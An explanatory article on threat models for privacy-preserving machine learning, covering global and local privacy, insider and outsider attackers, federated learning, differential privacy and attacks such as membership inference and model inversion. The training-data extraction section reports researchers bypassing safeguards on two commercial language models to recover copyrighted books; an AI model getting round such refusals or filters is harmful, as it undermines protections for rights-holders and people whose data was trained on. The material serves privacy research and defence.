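# Threat models for privacy-preserving machine learning: global and local privacy, outside and inside attackers

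## Who takes part in a machine-learning service and which techniques protect their data

Privacy-preserving machine learning (PPML) techniques let someone train or use a model while limiting what others learn about the data involved. They are needed because models learn from examples, and useful examples are often private, such as medical records or the messages people type on their phones. No single technique protects this data from everyone. For example, a hospital can encrypt its records so that a cloud company can train a model on them without reading them, but an outsider who later queries the model may still find out who was a patient.

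A threat model makes a claim of protection precise by stating who might attack a system, what they can access and know, and what must stay hidden from them. Each application should have its own threat model, because these details depend on what data goes in, what comes out and what the service is for. For cases where the application is not yet decided, *Which PPML Would a User Choose?* (Löbner, Pape and colleagues, 2024) proposes a generic threat model. It divides attackers into outsiders, who can only send inputs to a model and read its outputs, and insiders, who belong to the organisations that build and run it. Protection against outsiders alone is called global privacy, and protection that also holds against insiders is called local privacy. Both terms come from *Federated Learning* (2019), a survey by Li, Talwalkar and colleagues.

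### The parties

Löbner and colleagues use the example of an app that screens a draft social media post for private information before its author publishes it. The app first checks whether the text contains private information and, if so, identifies the kind (financial or medical, for instance). The interface is based on one in *All apps do this* (Bracamonte, Pape and Loebner, 2022), which presents a mock-up of a phone app that highlights the sensitive phrases, names the topic and suggests a version that doesn't mention it. The user can accept the suggestion, edit by hand, post the text unchanged or cancel.

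To learn how people feel about such a tool, Bracamonte and colleagues showed 185 participants either the privacy app or a near-identical one that decorates the same kind of content with emoji and stickers. Those shown the privacy app worried more about surveillance, but the two groups were similarly worried about intrusion and secondary use of their data. The greater worry about surveillance is reasonable because the privacy app has to read every draft, including those that users decide not to post on its advice.

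Four parties have a part in the service:

- The data entity is a person whose posts train the model and who receives no result from it.
- The user is a person who sends private input, here a draft post, and receives a private result.
- The developer builds the model, on commission from the provider.
- The AI service provider runs the service and handles all communication with users and data entities.

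The AI service chain consists of the developer, the provider and anyone they hire to host the system. An insider is anyone in that chain. Data entities and users are both data subjects under EU data protection law, but a user has the app on a phone and can stop using it, whereas a data entity may never have opened it. The two groups overlap in the example because the service uses people's drafts to improve the model, so every user supplies training data as well as questions.

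### Where the data goes

The example starts with a model that the developer has already trained on posts from data entities. If the developer trained it in the ordinary way, with all the posts in one data centre, the developer can read every post, and so can the provider if it collected them. Users and outsiders see nothing at this stage. Löbner and colleagues leave protection during training out of their example and consider only users' inputs and outputs. They do note that adding federated learning after a central server has already trained on the posts gives the data entities no protection against insiders.

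Federated learning is a way to train on the users' drafts without collecting them. Phones keep their data and send model updates (gradients or changed weights) to a server that combines them. Avent, Kairouz and colleagues (2019), in *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning*, describe a typical training round in five steps. In the warning app it would go like this:

1. The server selects some phones from those that are idle, charging and on unmetered wi-fi. It sees which phones have checked in and nothing of their contents.
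2. The selected phones download the current model and a training program. Anyone with full control of one of these phones can now read the model's weights.
3. Each phone trains the model on its own drafts, perhaps using the owner's reactions to earlier warnings as labels. The drafts stay where they are, and nobody in the service chain sees them.
4. The phones return their updates and the server combines them. Unless some further technique prevents it, the server sees each phone's update separately.
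5. The server applies the combined update to the shared model. The developer sees the new model, and so do the phones in the next round.

The combining step has a simple mathematical purpose. In the formulation of Li and colleagues, the rounds search for weights w that minimise

F(w) = Σₖ pₖ Fₖ(w),

where Fₖ(w) is the average error of the model on phone k's own examples and pₖ is the weight of that phone, commonly its share of all the examples. Each phone can work on its own term of the sum, so the server needs only the updates. On mobile devices a round typically involves 50 to 5,000 phones, and a model needs somewhere between 500 and 10,000 rounds, which take one to ten days.

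An update contains no more information about a person than the raw data, and usually much less, but Avent and colleagues state that this provides no formal privacy guarantee. A server that knows the previous model and one person's update can sometimes work out a training example.

The last stage is the query, in which the app classifies a post that a user has drafted. If the model runs on the provider's server, the provider sees both the draft and the result. If the model runs on the phone, as it would in the federated version, the draft need not leave the phone, but the provider has given every user a copy of the model. An outsider in the generic threat model has much less access than the provider or a user with a copy of the model, and can only submit their own text and read the category that comes back.

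### What an attacker knows and does

The US standards institute NIST (2025) classifies attacks on machine learning by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. Privacy researchers mostly classify them with two pairs of terms, global versus local privacy and outside versus inside attackers.

Black-box access means seeing only a model's outputs, while white-box access includes its parameters and internal values. Avent and colleagues point out that someone who has partly compromised a device, such as a phone, may only be able to query the model on it, while someone with complete control has white-box access. The generic outsider has black-box access, and the generic insider has white-box access unless a technique prevents it.

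The other pair distinguishes attackers by behaviour. An honest-but-curious attacker follows the protocol but studies everything it sees, while a malicious one also deviates from the protocol. The first case is common and worth defending against. Daly, Eichner and colleagues (2024), who build such systems at Google, describe it in *Federated Learning in Practice* as an attacker who cannot write and deploy new code on the server but can store and analyse all the data the server receives. In the warning app, an employee with access to the logs would fit this description. A malicious provider could also tamper with the training itself, for example by adding fake phones to a round.

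What an attacker can see also depends on their position in the system. A curious server operator sees every message to the server in every round, while a curious phone owner sees only what the server sends in the rounds that phone joins.

### How a result is computed, and what it reveals

Avent and colleagues treat a federated task as a function f of everyone's data, whose result goes to an engineer or analyst. They separate how f is computed, including who sees the inputs and intermediate values, from what is computed and how much the result itself reveals about the people whose data was used.

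Even when the inputs to a computation are hidden, the result can reveal them. Suppose two colleagues use flawless cryptography to compute the sum of their salaries, and neither sees the other's figure. Each can still work out the other's salary by subtracting their own from the total. Models can leak training data in a similar way. Li and colleagues cite work in which researchers extracted sensitive text, such as a specific credit card number, from a language model trained on users' writing. Hiding the training process would not have prevented the extraction.

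Three families of techniques deal mainly with how a result is computed.

Secure multiparty computation (SMPC) lets several parties jointly compute a result without revealing their inputs to one another. Its cryptographic protocol replaces a trusted third party who would collect everyone's data and return only the answer. For a query to the warning app, the phone would supply the draft and the provider would supply the model. The phone would receive the category, and the provider would learn nothing about the text.

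Homomorphic encryption (HE) lets a provider compute on data without decrypting it. The phone would encrypt the draft, the provider would run the classifier on the encrypted text, and only the phone, which holds the key, could decrypt the result. Training is harder to protect this way because thousands of people contribute, and a server that held the key could decrypt any individual contribution.

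A trusted execution environment (TEE) is hardware that isolates a computation from the machine's operator, so a provider that owns the server cannot read the data a program on it is processing. The hardware also issues an attestation, a signed statement of which code it is running, which a phone can check before sending any data. Attestation only identifies the code, so someone still has to read the code and verify that it handles the data properly.

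For the question of what is computed, the standard tool is differential privacy (DP), a mathematical limit on how much one person's data can change the distribution of what is released. An algorithm meets the limit by adding random noise. In model training, the usual method is first to clip each contribution to a maximum size, so that no single one can matter too much, and then to add noise on a matching scale. Formally, a randomised algorithm A is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every set S of possible outputs and every pair of adjacent datasets D and D′,

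P(A(D) ∈ S) ≤ e^ε · P(A(D′) ∈ S) + δ.

When δ is zero, adding or removing the protected data can multiply the probability of any outcome by at most e^ε, so a smaller ε means stronger privacy. A nonzero δ, ideally a tiny one, allows for outcomes where that bound fails.

What differential privacy protects depends on how "adjacent" is defined. In the more common definition, two datasets are adjacent if they differ by one record. In the definition that Avent and colleagues use for federated learning, they differ by all the records of one person. The first definition does little for someone who has written 300 drafts about an illness, because it hides whether any particular draft was in the training data, but the other 299 still reveal the illness. The second hides the person's whole contribution. Two systems with the same ε can therefore protect quite different things.

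The size of ε also matters. If an attacker starts at even odds on whether a certain person's data went into a model, then at ε = 1 the output can move those odds to at most about 2.7 to 1, or a 73% probability. Daly and colleagues report that Google had launched more than thirty language models for its Gboard phone keyboard with ε between 0.994 and 13.69, at δ = 10⁻¹⁰. At ε = 13.69, the same calculation allows odds of roughly 880,000 to 1, which is very little protection by itself. This is a worst-case bound, and real attacks may come nowhere near it.

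Two further properties, which *Protecting User Prompts Via Character-Level Differential Privacy* (2026) states for the case δ = 0, explain why engineers speak of a privacy "budget". Nothing anyone does to a released result afterwards can weaken the guarantee. Repeated releases from the same data do weaken it: t releases at ε each give a guarantee of tε overall. (Engineers have tighter ways to keep the accounts, but the direction is the same.)

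Avent and colleagues add a third concern, verifiability, meaning that a party can prove it ran the computation it promised. The Gboard guarantees above held only if Google's server added the noise honestly, which nobody outside could check. *Toward provably private learning from federated data* (Daly, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) describes how Google has since rebuilt the system. In the old version, phones computed updates and the server had direct access to whatever they uploaded, so Google needed a protocol that showed the server only a sum of many updates. In the new version, phones encrypt the training data and upload it. A key service, which also runs in TEEs, releases the decryption keys only to programs on a published list, and each phone checks that list before it uploads. The training program runs inside TEEs and adds the noise there. The operator sees the results the program releases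 and which uploads each round used, but not what the uploads contain.

This stretches the meaning of "federated learning", which until then had implied that the data stays on the device. Google's researchers had already proposed in 2024 to define the term by people's control over their data and over the programs that may use it, wherever the computation happens. The change also goes against advice from 2019, when Avent and colleagues wrote that sending raw examples to a TEE was much less desirable than sending updates, because an attacker would get less from an update than from the data itself if the hardware's protection failed. Zachary Garrett and Daniel Ramage, who co-wrote that paper, also helped build the new system. The new system gives Google a differential privacy guarantee that outsiders can inspect and a better trade-off between noise and accuracy. In a live test, an English keyboard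 model performed on a par with its predecessor while using a third of the privacy budget.

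## Global privacy and local privacy: what the two levels mean

Li and colleagues sorted the various privacy definitions used in federated learning research into two categories. Global privacy requires that the model updates from each training round stay private from every untrusted third party other than the central server. Local privacy also requires keeping them private from the server.

In the warning app, global privacy lets the provider's server inspect each phone's update, but other phone owners and anyone who obtains the finished model must not be able to learn the update's contents. Under local privacy, the provider must not be able to learn them either.

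### Where the noise goes

Li and colleagues illustrate the two categories with drawings of a training round that include a randomised mechanism M, which makes data private, typically by adding random noise. Where M is applied depends on whether the server can be trusted. With global privacy, a trusted server receives the exact updates from the phones, combines them and applies M before releasing anything. With local privacy, the server might be malicious, so each phone applies M to its own update before sending it. The model is less accurate with local privacy because every phone adds noise, whereas a trusted server would add it only once.

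Noise that the server adds does not protect against the server itself. As *Local Layer-wise Differential Privacy in Federated Learning* (2026) explains, the server still has direct access to each phone's weights or gradients and can infer private information from them.

*Private Retrieval, Computing and Learning* (2021) makes the same division in terms of trust. In one of its threat models, the server is trustworthy and the analyst who receives the output is honest-but-curious. In the other, both are honest-but-curious. The second is close to local privacy but assumes a milder adversary, because Li and colleagues allow for a malicious server. A system can hide updates from a server that follows the protocol and still fail against one that doesn't, so two systems claiming local privacy may offer quite different protection.

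Some forms of privacy fall between the two levels. Li and colleagues cite a relaxed form of local privacy that assumes a less powerful attacker, which allows a more accurate model. They add that privacy needs may differ between devices, or between pieces of data on one device. For example, someone might want strict protection for drafts about their health but not for drafts about football.

### From one server to the whole AI service chain

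Löbner and colleagues wanted to help developers choose a technique for any machine-learning service, federated or not. Since they couldn't know the application in advance, they built a generic threat model from common attacks and organised it by the two levels.

In their version, the whole AI service chain replaces the server, so global privacy requires users to trust more parties than before. Someone who relies on it in the warning app has to trust the provider, the developer and a hosting company they may never have heard of.

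The list of things to protect also grew, from model updates to four assets: the data entity's data, the user's data, the model and the result. Löbner and colleagues took the last three from an earlier classification and added the first because the people who supply training data may not be the ones who use the service. The result needs its own protection because an insider who sees that the app labelled a draft "medical" learns something private about its author, even without seeing the draft.

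Finally, they replaced the formal mechanism with a checklist. On the outsider side, they ask whether a technique resists two attacks:

- Membership inference means deciding whether a given record was in a model's training data.
- Model inversion means reconstructing sensitive features of data from a model's outputs or parameters.

They also ask whether the technique protects each of the four assets from insiders. Everyone in the chain needs some access to do their job, so the technique only has to keep insiders from using the data for other purposes. Company rules about who may open which file don't count, because they aren't part of the technique. Attacks that try to corrupt the model's answers belong under robustness.

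A checklist can be used to compare techniques that have no common measure. Differential privacy comes with an ε and encryption doesn't, but both can be checked for whether they stop membership inference. The drawback is that a checklist covers only the attacks on it. Differential privacy limits what any attacker can infer about one person's participation, even by methods nobody has invented yet, whereas resistance to two known attacks doesn't guarantee resistance to a third. For example, an outsider might send the app enough texts to build a working copy of its model. The checklist omits this attack because it considers the four assets, including the model, only for insiders.

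### What each attacker can do

Löbner and colleagues make the following assumptions about the two attackers:

| | Outsider | Insider |
|---|---|---|
| Position | Not part of the AI service chain | Part of the AI service chain |
| Prior knowledge | None about the data or the model | May have additional information about the user or data entity |
| Physical access | None | Has access to the infrastructure |
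| Access to the model | Can submit inputs and receive predicted results | Has full access to the model and its predictions, unless a technique prevents it |
| Time | No stated limit on how long or how often they query | Can collect information about the data and model over time, unless a technique prevents it |

An inside attacker starts with access to nearly everything, and a technique is judged by how much of that access it removes. This is a sensible default because the designer must justify every restriction on the attacker.

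The assumptions about the outsider are more optimistic. Taken literally, "no information about the data" would rule out membership inference, because that attack starts with a record the attacker already has, such as a screenshot of a since-deleted post. In *Comprehensive Privacy Analysis of Deep Learning*, Nasr, Shokri and Houmansadr (2018) tested attackers with different amounts of prior knowledge, and even the least informed had data of the same kind as the training set. It seems best to read the assumption to mean that the outsider has no inside information but may have anything they could find in public.

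The table also doesn't specify whether the insider follows the protocol. Elsewhere, Löbner and colleagues assume that the developers who use their framework to choose a technique are honest and unbiased. But developers are part of the service chain, so they are possible attackers. A provider that takes the insider threat seriously would want someone other than the developer to check the choice of technique.

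### How to build a generic threat model

The same approach can be turned into a procedure for other services. Here it is with the warning app as the example.

1. **Assets.** List what must stay hidden. The app has the posts that trained the original model, the users' drafts, the model and the category it assigns to each draft. Some assets are easy to overlook, such as the fact that a user cancelled a post after seeing a warning.

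2. **Parties.** List everyone who handles an asset or could get near one, and mark who belongs to the service chain. For the app these are the data entities, the users, the developer, the provider, the hosting company and any stranger who opens an account.

3. **Access points.** Work out where each party could see something. Kairouz and colleagues, in *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning*, name four places in a federated system: the phones, the server, the models that training delivers to engineers, and the model in its deployed form. The engineers' models deserve particular attention because one engineer may receive a whole series of them from several training runs, and a series can reveal more than any single model. Lyu, Yu and colleagues (2020), in *Privacy and Robustness in Federated Learning*, also separate the training phase from the inference phase, when people use the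 finished model. An attacker who arrives in the second phase has missed the updates and has only the model to work with.

4. **Knowledge.** Write down what each attacker knows beforehand. An employee of the provider may know which account belongs to whom, and can then connect a draft without a name on it to a particular person. In the experiments by Nasr and colleagues, some attackers knew part of the training set already and used it to learn how a model treats data it has trained on.

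5. **Behaviour.** Decide whether each attacker is honest-but-curious or malicious. A malicious server can alter the model parameters it sends to the phones, change the model's architecture or distort the training, as *The Federation Strikes Back* (2024) describes. Nasr and colleagues measured how much difference this makes in a test with four participants and an image classifier. By studying the updates, a curious server could tell whether an image was in a participant's training data with 79.2% accuracy, where guessing would give 50%. A malicious server that tampered with the training and cut the participant off from the others' contributions reached 87.3%.

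6. **Goal.** State what each attacker wants to learn. If the aim is to make the app miss private information, the attack belongs in a separate threat model for robustness.

Four of the resulting attackers might look like this:

| Attacker | Access point | Knowledge | Behaviour | Goal | Relevant level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stranger with an account | The app's answers | A copy of someone's old post | Uses the app normally, with carefully chosen texts | Learn whether the post was in the training data | Global |
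| Provider's employee | Server logs | Which account belongs to whom | Honest-but-curious | Read drafts and their categories | Local |
| Developer | Models from every training run | How the training works | Honest-but-curious | Find out what particular users wrote | Local |
| Hosting company's administrator | The physical server | Little about individual users | Malicious | Copy drafts or the model from memory | Local |

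Each row can be turned into a requirement that is much easier to test than "the app is locally private." Under the second row, for example, an employee who can read the logs but can't change the code must not learn the text or category of anyone's draft.

Once the application is fixed, the designer can put numbers on these requirements. Kairouz and colleagues give an example in which a system guarantees differential privacy with parameter ε against a server administrator and a smaller ε′, meaning stronger protection, against the analysts who see the results. The guarantee against the administrator may hold only if the administrator can watch the server but not interfere with it, controls at most a fraction γ of the phones, and can't break encryption of strength σ. If the administrator exceeds those limits, the system may still offer weaker protection, with parameter ε₀ > ε.

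For a specific system, designers can also look for privacy threats with LINDDUN, a method that *Lessons from a Robotaxi* (Al-Momani, Balenson and colleagues, 2025) describes as well established. The generic model is most useful before the details that a LINDDUN analysis needs are settled.

### Does local privacy include global privacy?

Li and colleagues define local privacy as global privacy with one more requirement, so any system that provides local privacy also provides global privacy.

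When the phones add the noise, there is also a mathematical reason. Let V be everything the server receives from the phones during training. The finished model is then some function g(V), and so is anything else an outsider could learn about the phones' data from the service. If V is ε-differentially private, g(V) is too, because no amount of later processing can weaken the guarantee. Phone owners therefore have at least as much protection from outsiders as they have from the server. (This covers only data that reached the server with noise on it. It does nothing for the posts that trained the original model.)

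The argument fails when a system relies on encryption instead. Suppose the provider could train the model and answer queries entirely on encrypted drafts, and only the phone that asked a question could decrypt the answer. The provider would learn nothing from the drafts. But decrypting the answer takes the phone's key, so the decrypted answer isn't a function of anything the provider can read, and a guarantee about what the provider sees doesn't limit what the answers reveal. A stranger with an account has a key for their own queries, and could use the answers to test whether somebody's draft was in the training data.

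Ren, Yang and colleagues write in *Belt and Braces* (2024) that privacy is "essentially orthogonal to confidentiality", because even a securely trained model can leak its training data.

Secure aggregation, a protocol that lets a server learn the sum of many updates but no single one, is a less extreme case. Li and colleagues describe a version that fits their definition of local privacy because the server sees the exact total but not the individual updates. But the total is added to the shared model without noise, and every participant receives that model. In a four-participant test by Nasr and colleagues, a participant who saw only the combined parameters could still identify the others' training images with 72.2% accuracy. With a different image classifier, accuracy fell from 89.0% with two participants to 67.2% with five, so a training round with thousands of phones should reveal much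 less about any one of them.

Löbner and colleagues describe local privacy as protection against "all entities", which includes global privacy. Their framework, however, scores the two levels separately, and the local score concerns only insiders, so a technique could get full marks against insiders and none against outsiders. Homomorphic encryption gets full marks on both, partly on the grounds that only the client can decrypt the result. That stops an eavesdropper, but the outsider in their threat model submits inputs and receives results, and is therefore also a client.

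Other terms avoid this ambiguity. In a blog series with the UK government, NIST uses "input privacy" for techniques that keep an attacker from learning anything about the inputs to a computation, such as model updates, and treats attacks on the trained model as a separate class. A later post in the series, the Responsible Technology Adoption Unit's *Protecting Trained Models in Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning* (2024), explains that a complete system must also protect the trained model. A designer who uses the terms global and local should likewise treat protecting the inputs and protecting the trained model as separate questions. Protection from insiders can be expected to extend to outsiders only if the noise was added before the data left the phone.

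### Other meanings of the same words

Local privacy is a goal, and local differential privacy (local DP) is one way to reach it. In local DP, each person adds noise to their data before sending it. Secure aggregation, homomorphic encryption and trusted execution environments can also keep data from a server, without local DP's noise.

The word "global" is also ambiguous. *Differentially Private Meta-Learning* (2019) uses "global DP" for what most researchers call central DP, where a trusted party adds noise to a combined result. Its table of earlier federated systems labels some of them "Global + MPC", where MPC is another abbreviation for secure multiparty computation. If the cryptography hides individual contributions from the server, such a system can offer local privacy even though its differential privacy is global.

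Whether a method is called global or local depends on the point of view. Li and colleagues describe the paper's method as locally differentially private, while the paper's table lists it as "task-global". Each device combines its own records and adds noise to the result before sending it to the server. The device is trusted with the raw records, as in global DP, and the server receives only noisy data, as in local DP.

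Nasr and colleagues apply the words "global" and "local" to attackers. Their "global attacker" is the server, which sees every participant's updates, and their "local attacker" is a single participant, who sees only the combined model. The global attacker is therefore the only party that global privacy allows to see each participant's updates, and protecting against it requires local privacy.

*EIFL* (2026) uses "global model privacy" in yet another sense, to mean protecting the global model, which all participants in federated learning share, from an untrusted server. Löbner and colleagues would count this as local privacy because it protects the model against an insider.

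The meanings of "insider" and "outsider" also vary. Lyu et al. and Ren et al. both define insiders as the server and the participants in training, and outsiders as eavesdroppers and users of the finished model. A user of the warning app whose phone helps train the model is an insider by that definition. In the generic threat model, the same user is outside the service chain, even though their phone may hold a complete copy of the model.

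## Outsiders who can only query the model

The outsider in the generic threat model can only submit texts and read the responses, which contain more information in some services than in others. *From Models to Services* (Zhou, Luo and colleagues, 2026) defines a "query-only user" of commercial language models, who can make a limited number of queries and receives text, sometimes with log-probabilities (the model's figures for how likely each word was). The warning app might return only "medical", or it might return "medical, 97.3%". Several of the attacks below depend on that extra number.

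Attackers use this access for membership inference, model inversion and training-data extraction, in which they get the model to output passages from its training data.

### Membership inference

Membership in the training data can itself be the private information. If a developer trains a model on posts from a support group for people with an eating disorder, anyone who can show that a post was in the training data learns its author's diagnosis.

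The attack works because models tend to behave differently on examples they trained on, usually by giving more confident and more accurate answers. High confidence alone doesn't show that an example was in the training data, because any decent classifier will confidently label "I was diagnosed with diabetes" as medical even if it never saw that sentence. The attacker therefore also needs to know how a model would respond to the sentence without having trained on it.

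Shokri, Stronati and colleagues (2016), in *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models*, solved this by training imitations of the target, which they called shadow models and later researchers mostly call reference models. The attack has four steps:

1. The attacker gathers data that resembles the target's training data and trains several reference models on different parts of it. They know exactly which records each of these models trained on.
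2. They query each reference model with records from its training data and with records it has never processed, and label the outputs "in" and "out".
3. They train a classifier, the attack model, to tell the "in" outputs from the "out" outputs.
4. They send the candidate record to the target and pass its answer to the attack model, which returns a score. If the score is above a chosen threshold, they conclude that the record was in the training data.

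An attacker who doesn't know how the target model works can rent the machine-learning service that trained it. Shokri and colleagues did this with services from Google and Amazon. In one test, the target models sorted shoppers into 100 purchasing styles based on which of 600 products they had bought. The researchers tried to identify which shoppers' records had been used to train the target. Half of the records tested had been, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. The attack's median accuracy was 94% against Google's model and 74% against Amazon's.

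Much of this leakage came from overfitting, where a model fits its training data much better than new data. Google's model classified 99.9% of its training records correctly but only 65.6% of other records. On a census dataset where the two figures were nearly equal, the attack did no better than guessing. Overfitting wasn't the only factor, since one of the Amazon models was more overfitted than Google's but leaked less. The number of possible answers also mattered. When the researchers sorted the same shoppers into two styles instead of 100, the attack's precision (the share of supposed members that really were members) fell from 93.5% to 50.5%. An app with a handful of categories should therefore leak less than one with hundreds.

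The attack can be much simpler than this. *ML-Leaks* (2018) replaces the many reference models with one. In *Privacy Risk in Machine Learning* (2017), an attacker who only applies a threshold comes "surprisingly close" to the accuracy of the original attack. *Privacy Risks of Securing Machine Learning Models against Adversarial Examples* (2019) uses a similar threshold for most of its experiments, treating high confidence as the sign of membership.

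On large language models, these low-compute attacks often do no better than guessing, which could mean that the models leak little or that the attacks are poor. To find out, Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues ran one of the strongest known attacks at a scale nobody had tried before in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models* (2025). They trained over 4,000 reference models of 10 million to 1 billion parameters on web text.

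For each experiment they took a pool of texts and trained every reference model on a random half of it, so that any given text was "in" for about half the models and "out" for the others. They then measured the loss, a number that is high when a model predicts a text badly. The two groups of models give two distributions of losses for a text x, and the attacker checks which of them better fits the target's loss ℓ:

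Λ(x) = p(ℓ | x in the training data) / p(ℓ | x not in the training data).

A ratio well above 1 points to membership, and a ratio of 1 is no help at all.

Hayes and colleagues summarise the results as AUC, the probability that a random member gets a higher score than a random non-member. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect attack gives 1. Against models trained in the usual way, with one pass over the data, the AUC was between 0.547 and 0.699, and larger models weren't consistently more vulnerable. When a 140-million-parameter model was trained for ten passes over the same data, the AUC rose from 0.573 after the first pass to 0.797 after the last.

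An average like this can hide people who are at much greater risk. Of the 1,000 texts with the highest scores against the 140-million-parameter model, 713 were in its training data. Longer texts and those that came late in training were easier to identify. It is hard to say whether the results carry over to commercial models, which are far larger, because few researchers can afford to train even one reference model of that size.

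### Model inversion

In model inversion, the attacker tries to recover the content of a record. *Model Inversion Attacks that Exploit Confidence Information and Basic Countermeasures* (Fredrikson, Jha and Ristenpart, 2015) tests the attack on surveys and photographs of faces.

In the survey version, the attacker knows most of a person's answers and wants the missing one. They query the model with each possible value and compare its prediction with what they know about the person. They choose the value that fits best, after allowing for how common each value is. One model was trained on a survey about steak and risk-taking that also asked whether people had ever cheated on a partner. With four queries per person, the black-box attacker found 21.1% of those who had said yes, and 85.7% of the attacker's "yes" guesses were correct. On a larger survey, where the sensitive question was about pornographic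 films, only 38.8% of such guesses were correct. An attacker who could download the model, including counts of how many training records followed each branch of its decision tree, made no incorrect "yes" guesses in either survey.

To reconstruct a face, an attacker who has only a person's name starts with a blank image and keeps adjusting the pixels to raise the model's confidence that the picture shows that person. Fredrikson and colleagues trained three models on photographs of 40 people and asked online workers to match each reconstruction to a real photograph. For the simplest model, the workers picked the right person up to 87% of the time.

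That attacker had white-box access. An attacker limited to queries has to find each adjustment by trial, which takes roughly two queries per pixel, or more than 20,000 for one step on these small images. The whole attack took about a minute against the simplest model, but Fredrikson and colleagues estimated 50 to 80 days per face against the other two. Rounding the simplest model's confidence scores to the nearest 0.05 stopped the black-box attack from producing a recognisable face. *The Secret Revealer* later introduced a method that inverts deep neural networks with high success rates, and described earlier attempts on neural networks as unconvincing.

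Shokri and colleagues doubt that inversion always breaches privacy. The face attack recovers what is typical of a category, and the result is a portrait of a person only because each category is one person. When they inverted a model that recognises ten kinds of object, such as trucks and frogs, they got blurs that matched no training image. They also point out that a useful model learns real correlations. If certain habits correlate with infidelity, an attacker can use the model to infer infidelity from those habits even in people who never took the survey, and the developer can't prevent that without making the model useless.

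The survey experiments partly answer this objection. Fredrikson and colleagues found that both their attacks worked much better on people whose answers were in the training data, with precision up to 70% higher and recall (the share of true "yes" answers found) up to 20% higher. This difference is the added privacy risk of taking part, and a developer can reduce it.

### Training-data extraction

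A model that generates text can repeat its training data verbatim. Researchers usually test for this by giving a language model 50 tokens (words or pieces of words) from a training document and checking whether it produces the next 50.

Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting books from production language models*, tried to recover whole books from four commercial models in August and September 2025. They supplied a sentence or so from the start of a book and repeatedly asked the model to continue. For two of the models, they first had to bypass safeguards against reproducing such text. They counted only long passages that matched the book almost word for word. In their best runs on the first *Harry Potter* novel, they recovered 95.8% of the book from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 76.8% from Gemini 2.5 Pro, 70.3% from Grok 3 and 4.0% from GPT-4.1. Across the eleven copyrighted books they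 tested, most experiments recovered 10% of the book or less.

A famous novel is easier to extract than a private post, because copies and quotations of the novel probably occur many times in the training data, while the post may occur only once. The failure of the safeguards is more worrying. The providers had trained their models to refuse and had added filters, but someone who could only send queries could still recover the text.

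If the warning app only names a category, it can't reproduce anyone's post. But the mock-up that Bracamonte and colleagues showed participants also suggests a rewritten post, and if a language model writes that suggestion, it becomes possible to extract posts from the training data. Developers could easily miss this because the new feature changes neither the training data nor who can access the service.

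Testing a model for membership inference is a poor substitute for testing it for extraction, and vice versa. An attacker may be able to tell that a text was in the training data even when the model is very unlikely to reproduce it. When Hayes and colleagues tried to extract the texts that their membership attack had identified most confidently, even the easiest one to extract would have taken about 230,000 attempts for a 90% chance of success.

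### What the outsider knows beforehand

Nearly every attack described so far starts with some information about the data, although the outsider in the generic threat model is supposed to have none. The survey attacker has most of a person's answers, the face attacker has a name, and Ahmed and colleagues had the opening of each book. The closest thing to an attack that starts with no information is one they mention from earlier research, in which simple repetitive inputs made older versions of ChatGPT output training text.

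For membership inference, it helps to separate the candidate record from the similar data used to train reference models. The attacker always needs the candidate but can do without the similar data, at a price. Shokri and colleagues measured the price on Google's 100-style shopping model:

| Data for the reference models | Precision | Share of members found |
|---|---|---|
| Real records from the same population | 93.5% | 99.4% |
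| Artificial records based on how often people buy each product | 79.5% | 99.1% |
| Artificial records made by querying the target | 89.6% | 52.6% |

The attacker in the last row knows only the format of a record. They start with a random record, change some of its entries and keep the changes that make the target more confident. Records that the target classifies with high confidence should resemble its training data. The researchers made 30,000 artificial records at an average of 156 queries each, or about 4.7 million queries in total. The generic threat model allows this attack because it sets no limit on queries, but a real provider would probably notice so many.

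The method did badly on purchasing styles that were rare in the training data, and Shokri and colleagues expect it may fail on complicated inputs such as high-resolution images. A social media post is probably closer in complexity to such an image than to a list of 600 yes-or-no entries.

An uninformed outsider is therefore weaker than an informed one but can still do harm, and a test that assumes an uninformed attacker can make a service look safer than it is. The attack may fail only because the tester had no good reference data, while a former partner has screenshots of the posts and a competitor has its own collection. *ML-Leaks* gives its first attacker data from the same distribution as the target's, and notes that Shokri and colleagues did the same in most of their experiments. A fair test of the warning app should also use real candidate posts and a separate collection of similar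 ones. If the developer also wants to know how an uninformed outsider would fare, they should report that result alongside the main one.

Hayes and colleagues instead assumed a very strong attacker, who draws reference data from the same pool as the target model's training data, trains 128 models of the same design and can see the target's loss, which many services don't reveal. No real outsider has all of this, but the results are useful as an upper limit on what weaker versions of the attack could achieve.

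Testers also need to choose non-members carefully. Hayes and colleagues criticise earlier studies that reported an AUC of around 0.8 against large language models. Those studies used texts published after a model's training cutoff as non-members, so an attack could succeed just by telling newer texts from older ones. In controlled tests, the same kinds of attack often did barely better than guessing.

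### Training with central differential privacy

Shokri and colleagues tried several simple defences on their own shopping model, against which their attack was 92% accurate. Rounding the model's probabilities to one decimal place reduced this only to 89%. Returning the category alone, with no probabilities, reduced it to 66%, still well above guessing, because models make different mistakes on members and non-members. Regularisation, which penalises large parameters to reduce overfitting, cut the attack's accuracy to 77% and made the model more accurate on new data. Stronger regularisation cut the attack's accuracy to 53%, but made the model less accurate than it was with no defence.

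These measures are worth taking, but they come with no guarantee against a better attack or a better-informed attacker. Central DP, in which a trusted server adds noise during training, provides one. The usual method is a modified form of stochastic gradient descent, the standard procedure for training neural networks. Nasr, Song and colleagues (2021), in *Adversary Instantiation*, describe it in terms that come down to four operations, which the server repeats for every training step:

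1. **Sample.** Pick a random batch B of training examples.
2. **Clip.** For each example, compute the gradient, the change to the model's parameters that would reduce its error on that example. If the gradient is longer than a fixed bound b, shrink it to length b. With b = 1, a gradient of length 5 shrinks to a fifth of its size and one of length 0.4 stays as it is.
3. **Sum and add noise.** Add up the clipped gradients, divide by the size of the batch and add Gaussian noise Z, on a scale proportional to b. Then update the parameters θ with step size η:

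   θ_new = θ − η · ( (1/|B|) · Σ clip_b(gradient) + Z ).

4. **Track ε.** Add the privacy cost of this step to a running account.

Without clipping, no fixed amount of noise would be enough, since a single unusual example could produce a gradient large enough to stand out from it. Nasr and colleagues note that simply adding up the privacy loss from each step gives an ε far above 10,000 for an accurate neural network, which is meaningless as a guarantee. In 2016, a more careful accounting method made it possible to prove values below 10 for the same training procedure.

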